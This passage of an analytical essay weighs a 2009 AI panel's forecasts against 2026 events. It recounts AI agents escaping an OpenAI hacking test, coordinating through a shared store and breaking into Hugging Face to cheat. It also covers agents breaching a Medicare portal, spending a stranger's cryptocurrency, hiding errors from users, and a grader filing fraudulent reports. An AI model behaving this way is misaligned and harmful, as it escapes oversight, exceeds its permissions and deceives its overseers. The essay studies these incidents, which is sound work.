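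A forecast that something is unlikely has failed if the thing happens. It is untested if the thing could still happen and the years so far would have looked much the same whether or not the forecast was right.

### Crime, jobs and opacity

The panel's judgement on crime has held up best. It wanted research to start before anyone had used AI maliciously. According to Infobae, AI100's third report cites FBI figures of nearly $21 billion in US losses to scams and online crime in 2025, up 26 per cent from the year before, and attributes much of the rise to AI. The rise is about $4.3 billion, or a fifth of the total. AI may also have contributed to the other four-fifths, but the figures don't show how much.

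The chairs were less accurate about the method. They imagined malware that would study a person for a long time and then act in secret, whereas criminals mostly found it easier to imitate people, using cloned voices for fraud and extortion. Fake intimate images made without consent also increased by 1,600 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Markoff came closer in his New York Times article, where he asked what a criminal could do with synthetic speech that passed for a human voice.

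The evidence on jobs is mixed. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, their employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in jobs less exposed to AI. This is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the exposed workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10 per cent, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11 per cent.

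A study by Anthropic found no extra unemployment in the exposed occupations, but found that companies were hiring young people more slowly. In Denmark, AI had no effect on earnings or hours worked. The three results can all be true if companies keep their existing staff and recruit fewer beginners. That would be a mild form of job loss for now, but it matters for control because people learn to judge a machine's work by first doing the work themselves. A company that stops training beginners will eventually run out of people who can tell when the machine is wrong.

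Horvitz was right in 2009 that researchers were close to building systems too complex and opaque for people to understand. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that alignment and monitoring were still too far from solved for AI companies to keep going at full speed much longer (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). One of the company's examples was a model that, during development, wrote hidden notes reminding itself to hide errors from users.

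The notes were in ordinary language, an advantage Horvitz couldn't have counted on. Although nobody can work out a model's goal from its weights, people can read what it writes while it works. That helps only if someone reads it, and hardly anyone at OpenAI was doing so during the worst incident of 2026.

### The escape of July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards they need before release. In July 2026 it was running a very difficult test of this kind, called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards reduced. The agents taking the test were supposed to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this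 sequence:

- On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a software store that they could all use. Agents gradually turned the store into a message board, and they also found a way through it to the internet.
- In late May an OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the people who dealt with the later trouble didn't learn how important it was.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
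- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.
- From 10 July agents used passwords they had found online, and then a series of unknown security flaws, to get into Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had found and responded to an intrusion.
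- On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate. It traced the intrusion to its own models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that an independent investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models.

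The agents' aim was much less impressive than their methods. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in came from these 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so in many cases the agents spent days attacking another company for no gain in score.

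Some of the agents recognised the problem. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". A second wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its training had probably encouraged such behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. This case fits well with Christiano's worry about machines that pursue whatever people can measure.

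Of all the events of 2026, this comes closest to the scenario of a single system escaping. The agents left the place where people had put them, acted against their makers' wishes and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had wiped it. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as Omohundro would have predicted. The incident also partly answers the question of whether many copies of a model would work together, since these copies did so even though they had separate tasks and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

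But the agents worked together badly, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI found no plan that went beyond the test, and people could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026). The loss of control was therefore neither permanent nor very harmful. For about two months, though, OpenAI could have shut the agents down but didn't know that it should, which is the situation Wiener described in 1960.

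The incident also resembles the malware that Horvitz and Selman imagined. They expected criminals or hostile governments to build it, but a company produced something similar by accident while testing its own product.

### Nineteen cases and a Medicare portal

After July, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and published what it found. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the total had reached 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

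The best-documented case is a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a Medicare statistics portal denied it access to some data. The agent got around the restriction and obtained statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Jose and Thomas (2026) wrote in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that this might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

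The delays were worse than the damage the breach caused. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. The delays totalled 92 days, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of them.

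For the Australian government, this was mostly an ordinary security failure. The portal was old and had a flaw that a human hacker could also have used, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It was less ordinary for OpenAI, because nobody at the company had chosen to attack anything. The spending from the wallet was similar. Both are examples of misalignment, but neither agent was trying to gain power or escape.

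Two of the other cases are more relevant to gradual loss of control, because the machine that failed was meant to check other machines. When an agent bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, the AI model that graded its work didn't consistently flag this. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Companies can't supervise thousands of agents without automatic graders, so faults in the graders may have wider effects than faults in any one agent.

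We can't calculate a rate of misalignment from the nineteen cases and the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI warned that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and it acknowledged some incidents only after other people had made them public, as Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* points out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from various sources in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. This list can't give a rate either, because it contains only cases that people noticed and wrote down.

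All this supports the panel's advice to study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Searching billions of records afterwards is a poor substitute for verification. Researchers don't yet know how to verify a large AI model, but they have a better chance of verifying the ordinary software around it, including the store through which the agents escaped, because people wrote that software line by line.

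### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system to process intelligence and propose targets. Maven included Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

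Accounts of AI's role differ. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Pentagon investigators found that faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI all contributed. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The head of Central Command said humans kept the final decision about what to attack.

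The Los Angeles Times traced the error to a much older problem. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People made the original mistake without any help from AI, but people were also supposed to catch it, and some of them relied on a machine that wasn't designed to do that. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that the staff had been relying on a check that didn't exist. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time for anyone to notice the mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an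 AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that no reporting so far shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in November, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian agency's summary of an analysis in Newsweek.

A better AI check might not have saved the school either. The testing company Vals gave several models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall clearly separated the school from the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. The test can't show what happened in February, and a model told to find targets may do worse than one asked whether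 a building is a school, but the result is a good reason to doubt that more AI would fix the problem. Anthropic said that today's models "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

Minab fits the gradual picture because an organisation came to trust a machine with a check that people used to make, and the mistake went through even though people formally kept all their authority. No system disobeyed or deceived anyone. The US military has not lost control permanently, since it could still stop using Maven or change its procedures. But the case is uncomfortably similar to the hypothetical benefits agency, because in both the reviewers keep their powers but lose the time and information to use them.

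The strike also bears on a question the AAAI panel's legal subgroup raised about who is responsible when a machine advises on a target. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, so using AI did not excuse the state. It is still undecided how much of the blame belongs to commanders, analysts or software companies.

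### Forecasts that nobody can mark yet

The absence of a catastrophe since 2009 is only weak evidence in the panel's favour. Suppose one person in 2009 put the chance of a large-scale loss of control over the next century at 1 per cent, and another put it at 20 per cent, both spread evenly over the years. The first would have given a 99.8 per cent chance that nothing would happen by 2026, and the second 96.3 per cent. Seventeen years without a catastrophe therefore favour the first person's estimate by a factor of only 1.04. Even that factor is too high, because the systems of 2010 could not have taken over anything, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence.

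The incidents of 2026 don't refute the panel either. They make some steps towards a large-scale loss of control more believable, such as models breaking rules they understand, leaving a closed environment and cooperating without permission. But nobody has seen a model keep a goal of its own for months, or hold on to power against people trying to take it back.

The panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion is also untested, but one reason for it, that no project existed to build self-improving machines, no longer holds. OpenAI and Anthropic now run such projects openly, although the speed-up they have measured so far falls well short of an explosion. McAllester guessed that an explosion could happen within a couple of decades, which leaves a few more years.

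The chairs' description of progress as "relatively graceful" was a fair summary of the past, but it failed as a guide to what would come next. The field did not foresee the success of neural networks or ChatGPT.

The advice to reassure the public has held up worst. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by AI100's panel, 56 per cent of experts but only 17 per cent of the American public expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The Decoder (2026) reports that only 23 per cent of Americans see its effect on the labour market as positive. More importantly, the profession disagrees too much to honestly tell people that scientists are comfortable. Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI, but in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow development. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic,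 put the chance that AI eliminates all humans in the next decade above 10 per cent.

The panel's concern about fear had some basis. AI100's report cites an experiment in which people who heard that AI replaces jobs took less part in politics. If frightening people makes them give up, warnings could weaken the public control they are meant to protect. That is a reason to tell people what they can do, and the panel could have said so without promising that the danger was small.

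### Slow the models, fix the flaws or reform the institutions?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the most dramatic conclusion from the events of July. In an essay of 12 September, he wrote that the agents had "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective", and that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. According to the Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, he thought such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months if abilities kept growing without enough guardrails. He wanted common safety standards and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. He proposed that companies keep developing AI until their models approached dangerous abilities, then slow or stop until the safeguards worked.

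In November he proposed legislation based on this in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Governments would require risk assessments and outside tests, and could block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei exaggerates when he describes the swarm as fanatically devoted. The agents ignore each other's requests, and in OpenAI's account they look more like a disorderly crowd. He gives a date for his forecast, which the panel did not, but the condition about guardrails makes the forecast hard to test. If humans still control the internet in September 2027, he can credit the guardrails. He also runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and critics have long suspected AI executives of using such warnings to advertise their products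 or to obtain rules that suit them.

The waiting period is his most useful idea, but it is only worth having if it is longer than the time a company needs to discover what its last model did. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 67 to find the payment from the wallet. A 60-day wait would have ended before the company knew about the payment, while a 90-day wait might have been enough. Monitoring has improved since, so detection should now be faster.

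A Bloomberg editorial from October, which The Korea Times reprinted as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, takes a calmer view of the same events. It blames the incidents on "oversight and engineering flaws" that known security practices, such as better isolation and constant monitoring, can reduce. It recommends outside audits, confidential reports of dangerous abilities and clearer liability. It also cites an AAAI presidential panel, without specifying which one, as evidence that experts don't agree that AI is likely to cause extinction. This claim is much weaker than the 2009 judgement of "low likelihood" and much easier to defend.

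The editorial is right about how the agents got out. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, ignored an alarm and failed to pass on what one of its teams had seen. But security practices only address whether agents can break out, and the investigation also found that training had rewarded them for trying. Forlini notes that this problem has no known complete solution. Blaming oversight isn't very reassuring anyway, because people who fail to oversee a system they could have stopped are already some way towards losing control of it.

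Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

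The employment studies fit this view fairly well, since very capable models have so far had modest effects on work. Minab fits it less well, because institutions there quickly adopted a system that depended on a database they had been slow to repair. If organisations adopt AI faster than they update their checks, their slowness increases the danger.

The 2009 emphasis on resilience has better support. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion largely with its own AI and disclosed it publicly three days before OpenAI's decisive alarm. Australia's systems never detected the agent in the Medicare portal, and the government learned of it only when OpenAI emailed.
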